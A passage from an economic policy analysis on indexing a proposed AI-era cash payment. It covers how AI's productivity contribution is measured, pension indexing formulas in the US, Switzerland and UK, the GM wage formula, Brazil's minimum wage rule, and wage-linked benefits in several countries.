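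Growth accounting is harder to apply to AI because there is no official measure of the AI capital stock. Many smaller firms also pay for AI by subscription, which is an operating expense, so it doesn't count as their capital. Baslandze and colleagues find that additional capital explains only a small part of the productivity gains at the typical firm. Growth accounting also credits a data center in full, without accounting for what its owner would have built instead.

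Comparisons between AI users and non-users are based on actual results, but they can't simply be summed to give a national figure. One study found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a task in 56 percent less time. Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity in the economy as a whole (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). This may be partly because most work falls outside those two uses. Also, if a firm with AI takes customers from a firm without it, the gap between them widens even though the economy has gained little.

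Highfill and Samuels classed a sector as AI-intensive if it was in the top quarter by the share of companies that reported using AI in 2022, and checked whether its productivity then diverged from earlier trends. TFP growth in AI-intensive sectors was about 2 percentage points a year higher in 2022 and 2023, relative to the rest. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they ranked sectors by AI use in 2018 instead.

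There are other reasons to doubt the 2-point effect. Only 5.2 percent of companies reported using AI in 2022, and a rate of about 7 percent was enough to put a sector in the top quarter for AI use. Large firms used it much more, but overall use was still low for such a big effect. TFP also fell in the other industries during those years, which widened the gap. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary.

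Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI has had a small effect so far on productivity growth in the US economy as a whole, and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) also found limited signs in output and labor market data of a broad transformation. Both describe the past, so they don't contradict forecasts of larger gains, and Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ before 2028.

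### Proposals for better data

In January 2025 the American Economic Association's statistics committee held a working session with 40 economists and other experts. The published summary, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), records participants' suggestions rather than agreed recommendations. The main suggestions were to protect funding for the Census Bureau's surveys of AI use, give researchers better access to company data and update the official codes for industries and occupations. Only one industry code mentioned AI, and no occupation code did.

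Participants also thought it urgent to measure how intensively firms use AI. Soon every business may answer "yes" when a survey asks whether it uses AI, even if its only AI is a feature in its search engine. The participants suggested separating firms that develop their own AI from those that hire outside specialists or buy products with AI built in.

Since then, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress have proposed a research hub to coordinate this work, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Anthropic (2026) has called for reporting requirements on AI developers, including itself, and for a government unit to track AI's effects. Better surveys would improve the inputs to the task-based formula and the comparisons between industries, but they still couldn't show what output would have been without AI.

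### Revisions

Agencies revise their figures as more complete records come in, so a payment based on early data can be wrong even when nobody has falsified anything. Suppose an agency reports productivity growth of 3 percent a year for five years and later revises it to 2.5 percent. A payment that started at $500 a month and followed the first reports would now be $579.64 instead of $565.70, or about 2.5 percent too high. If the law only raises the latest payment by the latest growth rate, that gap will be permanent. The error costs $13.93 a month per recipient, or about $17 billion a year for every 100 million recipients, and grows along with the payment.

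One remedy is to correct the level of the payment by recalculating it each year from the original base amount, using the newest figures for both the base year and the current year. If productivity grows by 2.5 percent in the sixth year, the correct payment is $579.85, so recipients get an increase of 21 cents. Each recipient keeps the roughly $484 already received in error. A bigger downward revision would mean either cutting the payment or freezing it until the correct amount catches up, and the law should specify which.

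The index values for the base year and the current year have to come from the same release. If a law fixes the base-year value at 117.7, the payment will drop sharply when the agency resets the index so that a later year equals 100. Using one release also helps when definitions change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis began counting software purchases as investment in 1999, which raised measured GDP. It also recalculated earlier years, so the ratio between two years changed much less than the level did.

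Another remedy is to wait for output data to be revised. Waiting two more years would avoid many of the revisions, though not all, because US agencies can revise output figures many years later. The delay would do little harm while growth is steady. But if growth jumped from 2 percent to 15 percent a year, the rate reached by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the delayed payment would soon be 21 percent below an up-to-date one.

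The law could also use first releases only and ignore revisions. Each amount would then be final as soon as the government announces it. Random errors partly offset one another over time, but if first releases tend to be too low or too high, the error builds up. The December 2026 revision to US third-quarter productivity raised its level by about 0.3 percent, and recipients would never have received that increase under this rule. Correcting the level is the best of the three options because it allows prompt payments without making early errors permanent.

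### AI's estimated part or all growth

Tying the payment to AI's estimated contribution has some appeal because it matches the stated purpose of sharing the gains from AI and doesn't commit the government to sharing growth from other sources. If AI adds little to productivity, the payment costs little more than at the start.

The size of the payment would depend on the method used to estimate AI's contribution to productivity. A $500 payment would rise to $505 after ten years, in constant prices, using the CBO's estimate of 0.1 percentage points a year, and to $535 using Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points. Whoever chose the inputs to the formula would in effect set the payment, and new studies would give people reasons to challenge the amount in court. Much of the data on AI use belongs to AI companies, which would have an interest in a low estimate if they had to fund the payment.

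A simpler method would attribute to AI only the productivity growth above a fixed baseline. This uses published data, but the baseline is hard to choose. The latest US figure for annual growth, 2.4 percent, is 0.3 percentage points above the average since 1947 but 0.9 points above the average for 2007 to 2019. And if AI only keeps growth from slowing, the excess is zero however much AI contributes.

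Tying the payment to all productivity growth avoids having to estimate what growth would have been without AI. With labor productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year, the $500 payment reaches $616 after ten years. Most of that increase might have nothing to do with AI, but growth from other sources also raises the incomes that a government can tax, and recipients have no less claim to a share of it. If the cost is a concern, the legislature can start with a smaller payment or pass on only half of the growth, and neither requires an estimate of AI's contribution.

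The two policies also become more alike as AI's contribution to growth increases. If AI brought growth of 15 percent a year, it would account for nearly all of that growth, and the payment would rise at about the same rate under either rule. If AI adds only a tenth of a percentage point a year, the estimate of its contribution is too uncertain to be worth putting into law. At half a point or a point a year, attribution would make a real difference to the payment, but the available methods aren't reliable enough to measure AI's share. An index of all growth is therefore better for the formula. Estimates of AI's contribution are still useful for budget planning, where a government can try several and revise its forecast without changing anyone's payment.

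## Pension formulas: following wages, prices or the higher of the two

State pensions are the largest cash payments that governments index, and governments have been indexing them for decades. The United States uses wages to set a new pension and prices to raise it afterward. Switzerland raises pensions by the average of wage and price growth. The United Kingdom raises them by whichever is higher, with a minimum increase of 2.5 percent.

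### United States: wages before the award, prices after

The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* sets out the calculation for a worker who turns 62, the earliest age for claiming a retirement benefit, in 2026. The agency first brings each past year's earnings up to a recent wage level:

indexed earnings = earnings that year × (average wage in 2024 ÷ average wage that year)

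The average wage in 2024 was $69,846.57, so earnings from a year when the average was half as high count double. Earnings from 2024 onward count at face value. The agency then averages the 35 best years into a monthly figure and applies a formula with three brackets:

monthly benefit = 90% of the first $1,286 + 32% of the amount from $1,286 to $7,749 + 15% of anything above

The law fixes the percentages, but the dollar limits follow the average wage. The Social Security Administration gets $1,286 by multiplying the 1979 limit of $180 by the ratio of the average wage in 2024 to that in 1977. The agency's average for 2025, $72,800.33, raises the limits to $1,340 and $8,077 for people turning 62 in 2027.

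Indexing the brackets matters as much as indexing the earnings. One worker in the Social Security Administration's *Benefit Calculation Examples for Workers Retiring in 2026* has average indexed earnings of $5,825 a month and a basic benefit of $2,609.80, about 45 percent of those earnings. If wages doubled and the brackets stayed fixed, much of the extra earnings would fall in the 15 percent bracket, and the basic benefit would rise by 46 percent instead of 100 percent. Indexing a payment but leaving its income limits in fixed dollars will cause the same problem.

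From age 62 on, the benefit follows consumer prices, even if the worker hasn't claimed it yet. Under a 1972 law, inflation was counted twice for future retirees, until Congress separated the two stages in 1977. The increase for January 2027 is 3.6 percent, or about $75 a month for the average retiree, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). Average wages rose by 4.2 percent in 2025, so the brackets for new retirees rise more than existing retirees' payments.

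The example of two workers with average earnings, Ann and Ben, shows the effect over a longer period. Both retire at 65, Ann in 2025 and Ben in 2040. In *Replacement Rates for Hypothetical Retired Workers*, Burkhalter and Rose (2026) calculate that benefits for such workers replace about 36 percent of career earnings in both cases. But because wages grow faster than prices in the projection, Ben's benefit buys more. In 2026 dollars, Ann's benefit starts at $25,835 a year and Ben's at $32,874. Ann's will still be $25,835 in 2040, when she is 80, so Ben's will be 27 percent higher.

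Suppose AI makes productivity grow one percentage point a year faster from 2026, wages keep pace, and inflation doesn't change. Ben turns 60 in 2035, and his earnings up to then are indexed to that year's average wage, which is about 10 percent higher than it would have been without the faster growth.

| Annual benefit in 2026 dollars | Ann, retired in 2025 | Ben, retires in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
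| Official projection | $25,835 | $32,874 |
| Productivity and wages grow one point faster | $25,835 | about $36,200 |

Ben gets roughly $3,300 a year from the faster growth and Ann gets nothing, although she may live to see twenty years of it. (These are the benefits that current law schedules. Social Security's trustees expect the program's reserves to run out in 2034, after which its income would cover only about four fifths of either benefit.)

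Leaving Ann's benefit unchanged saves the program money. The Social Security Administration estimates that if real wages grow by 1.74 percent a year instead of 1.14, the program's cost over 75 years falls from 18.10 to 16.82 percent of the wages it taxes. Higher wages raise tax revenue at once but raise benefits only as new people retire. If real wages grow by only 0.53 percent a year, the cost rises to 19.43 percent, because payments that follow prices don't slow down when wages do.

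Social Security payments also have a mild ratchet, so they can rise with the price index but don't fall with it. After prices fall, the law measures the next increase from the last year that brought one, so recipients don't get a raise when prices only return to their earlier level. If the price index goes from 100 to 98 and then to 101, recipients get no increase in the first year and 1 percent in the second. If the law compared each year only with the year before, they would get 3.1 percent in the second year, and the payment would stay about 2 percent ahead of prices permanently.

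### Switzerland: the average of wages and prices

Switzerland's old-age and disability pensions follow a mixed index, which gives equal weight to wages and prices:

pension growth = (wage growth + price growth) ÷ 2

If wages rise by 3 percent and prices by 1 percent, pensions rise by 2 percent. Pensioners therefore get half of any real wage growth and bear half of any real wage loss. If prices rise by 5 percent and wages by 1 percent, pensions rise by 3 percent and buy about 2 percent less.

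The Swiss government normally adjusts pensions every two years, but it can act sooner if prices rise by more than 4 percent in a year. In January 2027, pensions will rise by about 1.59 percent. The minimum full pension will go from 1,260 to 1,280 francs a month and the maximum from 2,520 to 2,560, which will cost about 1.055 billion francs (Brankovic 2026, *AHV-Renten steigen 2027*). The previous increase, in 2025, was 2.9 percent (Swissinfo, *Swiss pensions and child allowances to increase from 2025*).

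Unlike the American formula, the Swiss index moves the whole pension scale. Someone who retired in 2025 gets the same percentage increase as someone who retired in 2010, so two people with the same record don't end up with different pensions because of their retirement dates. But the index passes on only half of real wage growth, so the entire scale falls behind wages, and it does so faster when growth is higher. With real wage growth of 1 percent a year, a pension's purchasing power rises by 16 percent over thirty years, but the pension loses 14 percent relative to wages. With real wage growth of 4 percent, purchasing power rises by 81 percent, but the pension loses 44 percent relative to wages.

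The index has also added less to pensions lately than a one-time decision. In 2024, voters approved a thirteenth monthly pension, paid each December from 2026, which adds 8.3 percent to a year's pension. The index-linked increases of 2025 and 2027 together add 4.5 percent.

### United Kingdom: the triple lock

Under the triple lock, the British state pension rises every April by the highest of three numbers: year-on-year growth in average earnings for May to July of the previous year, consumer price inflation in the year to the previous September, and 2.5 percent. In most years this seems to add little expense, since the three numbers are often close together. It becomes expensive when prices grow quickly in some years and earnings in others.

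Suppose prices rise by 5 percent in one year and 1 percent in the next, while earnings rise by 1 percent and then 5 percent.

| Percent increase | First year | Second year | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices only | 5 | 1 | 6.05 |
| Earnings only | 1 | 5 | 6.05 |
| Average of the two | 3 | 3 | 6.09 |
| Triple lock | 5 | 5 | 10.25 |

After two years prices and earnings are both up by about 6 percent, so real earnings haven't changed, but the pension has gained 4 percent on both. It keeps that gain because the next increase starts from the higher amount. If this two-year pattern repeated for a decade, the pension would end 21 percent ahead of both. The cost of the lock therefore depends on how much growth rates swing from year to year, which is even harder to forecast than average growth.

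Something similar happened after the inflation of 2022. In April 2023 the pension rose in line with prices, by 10.1 percent, when earnings growth was 5.5 percent. In April 2024 it rose in line with earnings, by 8.5 percent, when inflation was 6.7 percent. The total increase over the two years was 19.5 percent. It would have been 17.5 percent with a price link and 14.5 percent with an earnings link.

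#### How the lock came about

From the mid-1970s, British law required the pension to rise with the higher of prices and earnings. Margaret Thatcher's government switched to prices alone in 1980. Earnings grew faster than prices over the next three decades, and the basic pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. The price link also became politically embarrassing in April 2000, when low inflation produced a raise of 75 pence a week. Parliament legislated in 2007 to restore the earnings link, and the coalition government that took office in 2010 added the other two parts of the triple lock.

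The lock first applied in full in April 2012. Of the fifteen increases from then to April 2026, six followed earnings, five followed prices and four followed the 2.5 percent minimum. Together they raised the basic pension by 81 percent. The law requires only the earnings link. The rest is a promise that each government has renewed, and Labour renewed it for the current parliament at the 2024 election.

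The pandemic distorted the earnings figure. In mid-2020 millions of employees were on furlough, many of them on 80 percent of their usual pay, and average earnings were about 1 percent lower than a year earlier. The earnings link alone would have frozen pensions, so Parliament had to pass a special law to allow any increase, and pensions rose by 2.5 percent in April 2021. A year later, measured earnings growth jumped to 8.3 percent because people were back on full pay and the loss of many low-paid jobs had raised the average for those still working.

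Under the lock, pensions would have risen by 8.3 percent in April 2022, mostly because workers' pay had returned to normal. The government suspended the earnings link for one year, and pensions rose with prices, by 3.1 percent. By April inflation had reached 9 percent, so the raise was worth much less than it had seemed when ministers announced it. The government restored the full lock for 2023 but did not make up the skipped increase, so every payment since has been about 5 percent lower than it would have been without the suspension.

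A formula that matched the pension to earnings growth over both years would have avoided the suspension. Earnings rose by about 7.2 percent over that period and pensioners had already received 2.5 percent, so the pension would have risen by a further 4.6 percent, without an exceptional law or an argument about which statistics to believe.

#### Cost and the case for and against

The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, estimated in July 2025 that the triple lock would cost £15.5 billion a year by 2029–30, about three times what the government had originally expected. It attributed the overrun to volatile inflation and earnings. It also projected that spending on the state pension would rise from about 5 percent of GDP to 7.7 percent by the early 2070s because of both aging and the lock.

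Supporters of the lock point out that thirty years of price indexing left the pension low, both relative to British wages and by the standards of other rich countries, and that most retired people can't make up the difference by working more. A rule that raises the pension faster than earnings can undo this gradually, so that no single budget has to fund a large increase. Younger workers also gain if the lock survives, because they will retire on the higher pension.

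Critics of the lock, who don't necessarily want a lower pension, mainly object that it keeps raising the pension relative to earnings without a target, by an amount that depends on the chance timing of changes in prices and earnings. It also gives wealthy pensioners the same percentage increase as poor ones. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute in London, has proposed that the government choose a target for the pension as a share of earnings, raise it to that level, and then let it follow earnings in the long run while protecting it from inflation each year.

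This proposal answers most of the supporters' arguments. If the pension is too low, deciding how high it should be is a better remedy than a ratchet. Their remaining argument is political. Governments that promised to review the pension's level let it decline for decades, while the lock has raised it under several prime ministers.

The triple lock will also push the full new state pension above the tax-free income allowance in April 2027. The pension has been £241.30 a week since April 2026, or £12,548 over 52 weeks, which is £22 below the allowance. The government has frozen the allowance until 2031, so even the lock's minimum increase of 2.5 percent will exceed that gap. In its November 2025 budget, the government said that people with no other income would not have to pay the resulting small tax bills. This spares them some paperwork, but someone with the same total income from a part-time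 job will still have to pay tax.

### How other OECD countries index pensions

Price indexing is the most common way to adjust pensions already being paid in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. France, Spain and Canada use it, and so does Italy, which gives the full increase only on smaller pensions. Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden follow wages in some form, though Sweden subtracts 1.6 percentage points a year from wage growth. Sweden and Germany also have clauses that slow pension increases when the system's finances weaken.

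The mixed formulas differ mainly in their weights. Norway, like Switzerland, averages wage and price growth. Finland gives wages a weight of 20 percent in its earnings-related pensions, and Poland adds at least a fifth of real wage growth to inflation. A few countries also use GDP growth. Portugal can raise pensions by more than inflation when GDP has grown quickly. Greece averages inflation and GDP growth but caps the result at inflation, so pensioners can lose from weak growth without gaining from strong growth.

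Australia comes closest to combining a price guarantee with a wage target. Its age pension rises with living costs, but the basic rate for a single person can't fall below about 28 percent of average male earnings. If a year of high inflation lifts the pension above that floor, the gain relative to wages isn't permanent, because wages can catch up before the floor applies again.

### What carries over to people of working age

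The American two-stage formula doesn't suit a payment to all adults because it needs an award date, which would have to be something like each person's eighteenth birthday. If real wages grew at the trustees' figure of 1.14 percent a year, an 18-year-old would start on 57 percent more than a 58-year-old was getting. At 3 percent, the 18-year-old would get more than three times as much. A single rate for everyone, adjusted by a single index as in Switzerland, avoids this gap.

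The triple lock is harder to defend for people who can work than for pensioners. A payment that keeps gaining on wages makes a job worth relatively less each year, and under the triple lock this happens because wages and prices fluctuate, not because anyone decided that work should matter less. If AI removed most paid work, a government might well want the payment to overtake wages, but it should then choose an index that grows faster, such as output or capital income.

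Working-age payments also have weaker political protection, even where pensions have a strong formula. From April 2016 Britain froze most working-age benefits for four years, while the triple lock raised the pension by 11 percent. Australia's unemployment payment follows prices, without the wage floor that the age pension has. A rule that has lasted for pensioners may therefore not last for the unemployed. Denmark uses the same wage-based adjustment for pensions and most working-age benefits. This may protect the working-age benefits, because a government that wants to change the adjustment risks opposition from both groups.

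The most useful thing to take from the pension formulas is a way to combine protection from inflation with a share of growth without the ratchet. The law can compare levels since the base year instead of annual growth rates:

payment = base amount × the larger of (prices now ÷ prices in base year) and (earnings now ÷ earnings in base year)

In the example where the triple lock gives 10.25 percent, this formula gives 5 percent in the first year and 1 percent in the second, for a total of 6.05 percent. Output per person in current money can replace earnings in the formula if the aim is to share gains that don't reach wages.

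This protection is weaker than the triple lock's, because the payment can buy less than it did last year, though never less than it did in the base year. If output per person has risen 30 percent more than prices since the base year and then drops by 10 percent while prices hold steady, the payment also drops by 10 percent. A legislature that wants to avoid this can borrow the American method, freezing the payment in a slump and resuming increases only when the index passes its old peak. Recipients then keep their cash income, but the government pays more than it would by following the index until output recovers, which could take years.

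## Sharing productivity growth through wages and linked benefits

When a pension is linked to wages, its share of productivity growth depends on how employers and workers divide that growth. A few rules have linked wages directly to productivity or output. General Motors included one in a 1948 union contract, the US government recommended one for the whole economy in 1962, and Brazil now uses one to set its minimum wage, which many of its pensions and benefits follow.

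### The annual improvement factor

In May 1948 General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers union (UAW) signed a two-year contract that set raises by formula. Workers got 11 cents an hour immediately and 3 cents more after a year, as Time reported, and each quarter their pay rose or fell with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of living costs. The 3-cent raise, called the annual improvement factor, was meant to give workers their share of rising productivity. With average pay at about $1.50 an hour, it came to 2 percent, which was GM's estimate of long-run productivity growth in the US economy.

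raise each year = price increase + trend growth in national productivity

If every employer followed this formula, and the trend was right, the labor share would stay constant.

Companies and unions usually negotiated each raise. Chrysler's contract with the same union, signed the same week, let each side reopen wage talks once before it expired in August 1950, according to *Wage Chronology*, an official record of Chrysler's pay. GM's formula made its costs predictable, and the company liked it enough to sign a five-year contract in 1950, with an improvement factor of 4 cents. The union had earlier sought a say in production and investment but gave that up in these agreements, which limited its demands to wages and benefits, according to *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts*.

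By 1952, two years into the five-year contract, the price clause had added 26 cents an hour to pay. Workers could lose that money if prices fell, so the union asked GM to move 21 cents of it into base pay, according to Time's *Wages & Salaries*. It also wanted a bigger improvement factor, since 4 cents became a smaller percentage of pay each time pay went up. GM didn't have to reopen the contract until 1955, but in May 1953 it raised base pay and increased the factor to 5 cents, MotorCities recounts. From 1955 the factor was 6 cents or 2.5 percent, whichever was larger. A law that states the growth term as a percentage keeps it from shrinking relative to pay.

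GM would have had trouble tying pay to its own productivity, which was probably growing faster than 2 percent. Its cars changed every year, so output per hour was hard to compare over time, and the union would have wanted to check the company's figures. Workers would also have had a reason to dispute how much each new machine contributed. With raises tied to the national productivity trend, workers accepted new machines and got the same raise whichever plant received them. Some contracts kept this bargain for decades. One with a raise due in December 2003, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Improvement Factor Clause in Contracts*, grants the increase because living standards depend on technological progress and on "a cooperative attitude on the part of all parties."

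The formula failed at the carmakers when productivity growth slowed. By the 1970s the factor was 3 percent a year, but from 1973 to 1979 US productivity grew by little more than 1 percent a year. Over six years, a 3 percent factor raises pay by 11 percent more than productivity growth of 1.2 percent can support. Oil prices also pushed up the cost-of-living payments, and Japanese competitors limited what the companies could charge. In 1979 Chrysler reopened its contract to cancel promised raises, because the federal government required this as a condition of guaranteeing its loans. GM and Ford later won similar relief, and in 1982 the UAW gave up the improvement factor at both.

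### The guideposts of 1962

In its 1962 report, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, proposed that pay and benefits in every industry should grow at the trend rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. These voluntary guideposts were meant to prevent inflation. Industries with faster productivity growth than average were supposed to cut their prices, and those with slower growth could raise them.

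Suppose productivity grows by 5 percent a year in car factories and by 1 percent in barbershops, and the average is 3 percent. If all wages grow by 3 percent, the labor cost of a car falls by about 2 percent a year and that of a haircut rises by about 2 percent, so prices are stable on average. Barbers get their share of the gains through wages, and everyone gets some through cheaper cars. If each industry instead paid out its own gains, car workers' wages would more than double relative to barbers' in twenty years, although the barbers worked just as hard. Barbershops would have to raise wages anyway or lose their staff.

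AI makes this argument more relevant because its gains may be concentrated in a few industries. A payment tied to productivity in software would grow at a very different rate from one tied to productivity in nursing homes, and a government could not use either to judge what the country as a whole can afford.

From 1964 the Council based its recommended wage increase on a five-year average of productivity growth, which was 3.2 percent. By 1966 the average had risen to 3.6 percent, but inflation was picking up, so the Council dropped the averaging method and kept 3.2. That summer airline mechanics went on strike and won raises of nearly 5 percent a year. Consumer prices rose by more than 3 percent during 1966, so a worker who accepted a 3.2 percent raise gained almost no purchasing power. In January 1967 the Council stopped recommending a specific figure for wage increases.

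The guideposts had no price term because they were supposed to keep prices stable, so once prices rose, workers who followed them had to give up real wage growth. GM's formula had a price term, but its growth term adjusted too slowly. A transfer rule built like GM's needs a schedule for updating the growth term when the productivity trend changes.

### Brazil's minimum wage

Brazil has the closest existing thing to a growth-indexed transfer. The government raises the minimum wage every January by inflation and by the economy's growth two years earlier:

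new minimum wage = old minimum wage × (1 + inflation) × (1 + real GDP growth two years earlier)

Inflation here is the change in the INPC, a consumer price index, over the twelve months to November. Brazil used the rule from 2006 to 2019 and returned to it in 2023, according to Congresso em Foco's *Projeto da LDO propõe salário mínimo de R$ 1.630 em 2026*. Since the end of 2024, Congress has limited the real increase to between 0.6 and 2.5 percent a year, the same range that Brazil's fiscal rules set for growth in federal spending.

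The union-backed research institute DIEESE sets out the calculation for 2026. Inflation was 4.18 percent and GDP had grown by 3.4 percent in 2024, which the cap reduced to 2.5 percent:

R$1,518 × 1.0418 × 1.025 = R$1,620.99

The government rounded this up to R$1,621 a month, about $295 at the time (Laboissière, *Brazil's new monthly minimum wage set at BRL 1,621*, 2026). Without the cap, it would have been R$1,636 (O Popular, *Salário mínimo de R$ 1.621 começa a valer nesta quinta*, 2026).

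The minimum wage is also the lowest amount that the national pension system pays to retirees and survivors, and most of its recipients get exactly that. The BPC, a benefit for poor people who are disabled or over 65, pays one minimum wage too. Its income limit is a quarter of that amount per family member, so each real increase in the minimum wage raises the payment and makes more people eligible.

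This makes the rule expensive. Particle's *Brazil Confirms 2026 Minimum Wage of R$1,621*, a news summary, gives the government's estimate that each additional real on the minimum wage costs about R$420 million a year. The R$103 increase therefore added about R$43 billion. Roughly R$27 billion of that only kept up with inflation, and the remaining R$17 billion or so paid for the real increase. By the same estimate, the cap saved R$6 billion in the first year by reducing the increase by R$15. The saving continues because the next increase starts from the lower amount.

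If AI sped up growth, the cap would take away most of the gain that the rule is meant to share. With GDP growth of 6 percent a year, the uncapped rule would raise the real minimum wage by 79 percent in ten years, and the capped rule by 28 percent. The capped minimum wage would fall by more than a quarter relative to GDP.

The two-year lag gives the government a final or nearly final growth figure before it sets the raise, but it also means that a large raise can arrive when growth is weak. GDP grew by 7.5 percent in 2010, so the minimum wage rose by 7.5 percent on top of inflation in 2012, when the economy was growing by less than 2 percent. The rule also doesn't cut the real minimum wage when GDP falls. GDP fell by about 7 percent in 2015 and 2016 together, but the real minimum wage stayed roughly where it was, and real increases resumed in 2019 although output was still below its earlier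 peak. The rule uses total GDP, not GDP per person, so population growth raises the minimum wage too. A drafter who copies the formula should use output per person and should hold back real increases after a slump until output has recovered.

#### Poverty and employment

According to the Brazilian research institute IMDS (2026), a higher minimum wage can raise low pay and reduce inequality, and it reduces poverty especially when the workers who benefit live in poor families. But if the minimum is too high for what local workers produce or earn, it can reduce employment or push people into informal work, where employers ignore it. The same minimum applies in São Paulo and in the poorest towns of the northeast, so it may be harmless in one place and too high in another.

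Brazil's record so far is better than many economists expected. Its minimum wage rose by 128 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2018. In a 2022 article in the American Economic Review, Niklas Engbom and Christian Moser attributed 45 percent of the large fall in earnings inequality over that period to the increase. They found only small effects on employment, partly because workers moved to more productive firms. But much of the increase came before the current rule and during a commodity boom, so it isn't strong evidence about what would happen if the minimum wage kept rising in an economy with fewer jobs.

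The effect on poverty depends on who gets the money. Linking benefits to the minimum wage has done a lot for older people, but nearly four in ten Brazilian workers are informal and have no enforceable right to that wage. Many of the poorest families have children and rely on Bolsa Família, a cash benefit that isn't linked to the minimum wage.

Brazil sets its minimum wage and a state benefit at the same amount, which AI could make a problem. Suppose AI doubles GDP, but a cleaner still cleans as many rooms an hour as before. If the minimum wage doubles along with GDP while cleaners' market wages lag behind, some cleaners may lose their jobs. Doubling the benefit wouldn't raise what employers have to pay, and although it may lead some people to work less, a government can address that separately. A transfer that follows output should therefore have its own base amount, separate from the minimum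 wage.

### Benefits that follow wages

Denmark, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Australia have linked some income support to wages, but the links differ in which wages count, how long the adjustment takes to follow wages and who gets it.

#### Denmark

Danish benefits rise every January by a percentage that the finance ministry calculates from private-sector wage growth two years earlier. According to a government answer to the Danish parliament, increases from 2025 to 2030 depend on wage growth from 2023 to 2028. Finansministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om satsreguleringsprocenten, tilpasningsprocenten og satstilpasningsprocenten for finansåret 2026* (2025) lists the 2026 increase as 4.5 percent. In a reply to parliament, Kristian Jensen, then finance minister, described a deduction of 0.3 percentage points from wage growth in ordinary years. The state has since put that money into pension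 savings for many recipients.

The two-year delay matters little while wages grow steadily, but it hurts recipients in a burst of inflation. When Danish consumer prices rose by 7.7 percent in 2022, benefits reflected wages from 2020.

In *Forslag til alternativ satsregulering*, Aarhus University economists Andersen, Kjeldsen and Svarer point out that recipients' real income dipped during the inflation, and propose an adjustment that would keep it steadier. They prefer shortening the delay in adjusting benefits to handing out temporary food checks or changing the sales tax on groceries. They also cite the OECD's view that the delay helped slow the recovery of consumer spending.

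Average annual pay can rise for reasons unrelated to productivity. When Denmark abolished a public holiday from 2024, employees got 0.45 percent more pay for working the extra day. Benefits would have risen too, two years later, although recipients had given up nothing. The employment ministry's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om arbejdsløshedsforsikring m.v* (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, 2024) proposed subtracting 0.45 percentage points from one year's benefit increase. An index of hourly pay would not have needed this correction.

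Sharing an index with pensioners has only partly protected working-age benefits in Denmark. Under a 2012 tax reform, most of these benefits rose more slowly than pensions between 2016 and 2023 and ended up about 5 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch law of 1991 ties both the minimum wage and benefits to wage growth but allows exceptions. The government defended this design in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het eindverslag* (1991), a paper for the lower house of parliament. Ministers may deviate from the link if wages are rising so fast that jobs are at risk, or if so many people are on benefits that taxes or contributions would have to go up substantially. For the second condition, the government has used a threshold of 82.6 people on benefits for every 100 in work.

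The government froze the minimum wage and the linked benefits in the mid-1990s and again from 2003 to 2005. AI could easily trigger the second condition for suspending the link. If it displaced many workers, more people would be on benefits and fewer in work, and the government could suspend the link when the most people depended on it.

The link also misses part of wage growth in normal years. It follows the raises in collective agreements and leaves out promotions, bonuses and other individual increases, which added about 1 percent a year between 1970 and 2009. If negotiated wages rise by 3 percent a year and actual pay by 4 percent, benefits fall 25 percent behind pay in thirty years. Some of that difference is reasonable, because people who are promoted do a different job. But the government eventually decided that the minimum wage had become too low. In January 2023 the minimum wage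 rose by 10.15 percent, including a special increase of about 8 percent on top of the normal adjustment, and linked benefits rose with it.

#### New Zealand

New Zealand linked its main working-age benefits to prices by law in 2010, switched to wages in 2020 and returned to prices in 2024. The minister, Carmel Sepuloni, announced in *Benefit Settings Rise In Line With Wages As Of 1 April* that the first wage-linked increase would be over 3 percent instead of 1.66 percent. In 2022 prices rose faster than wages, and the government made up the difference with a one-time increase.

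The National Party promised before the 2023 election to restore the price link, and Parliament repealed the wage link in February 2024. The Ministry of Social Development's *Supplementary Analysis Report* (2024) forecast how this would affect the weekly unemployment benefit for a single adult aged 25 or over.

| Weekly benefit in New Zealand dollars | Wage link | Price link | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
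| April 2023 (actual) | 337.74 | 337.74 | 0 |
| April 2024 | 353.73 | 356.33 | +2.60 |
| April 2026 | 383.74 | 374.32 | −9.42 |
| April 2028 | 407.72 | 389.57 | −18.15 |

A 4.5 percent cut by 2028 for around 362,000 recipients would save the government about NZ$670 million over the forecast period. The ministry also estimated that about 7,000 more children (plus or minus 4,000) would be in poverty by 2028, measured after housing costs.

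The gap has probably opened more slowly than this. The ministry expected wages to grow by 3.77 percent and prices by 2.25 percent for the April 2026 adjustment. StudyLink's *Changes to payments from 1 April 2026* shows that average wages actually grew by 2.91 percent and prices by 3.11 percent, so the price link gave recipients slightly more that year than a wage link would have. A year earlier, benefits rose by 2.22 percent and state pensions by around 3 percent, as Scoop's *Cost Of Living Support Coming For 1.5 Million New Zealanders* reports, because pensions were still linked to average after-tax wages.

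#### Australia

Since 1997, Australia has kept its age pension above a floor tied to wages but linked its unemployment payment, now called JobSeeker, only to prices.

In 1996 the unemployment payment for a single adult was 92 percent of the basic pension, according to Austaxpolicy. Including supplements, it was about 87 percent in the early 2000s and 79 percent by 2009, after years of strong wage growth. Then the government raised the pension substantially, and the figure immediately fell to 68 percent. The pension's link to wages therefore explains only part of the gap. After increases to JobSeeker in 2021 and 2023, the figure is still 67 percent. Since September 2026 a single pensioner has received up to A$1,237.70 every two weeks and a single JobSeeker recipient without children A$833.70, according to the Department of Social Services' *Social Security Payment Parameters* (2026).

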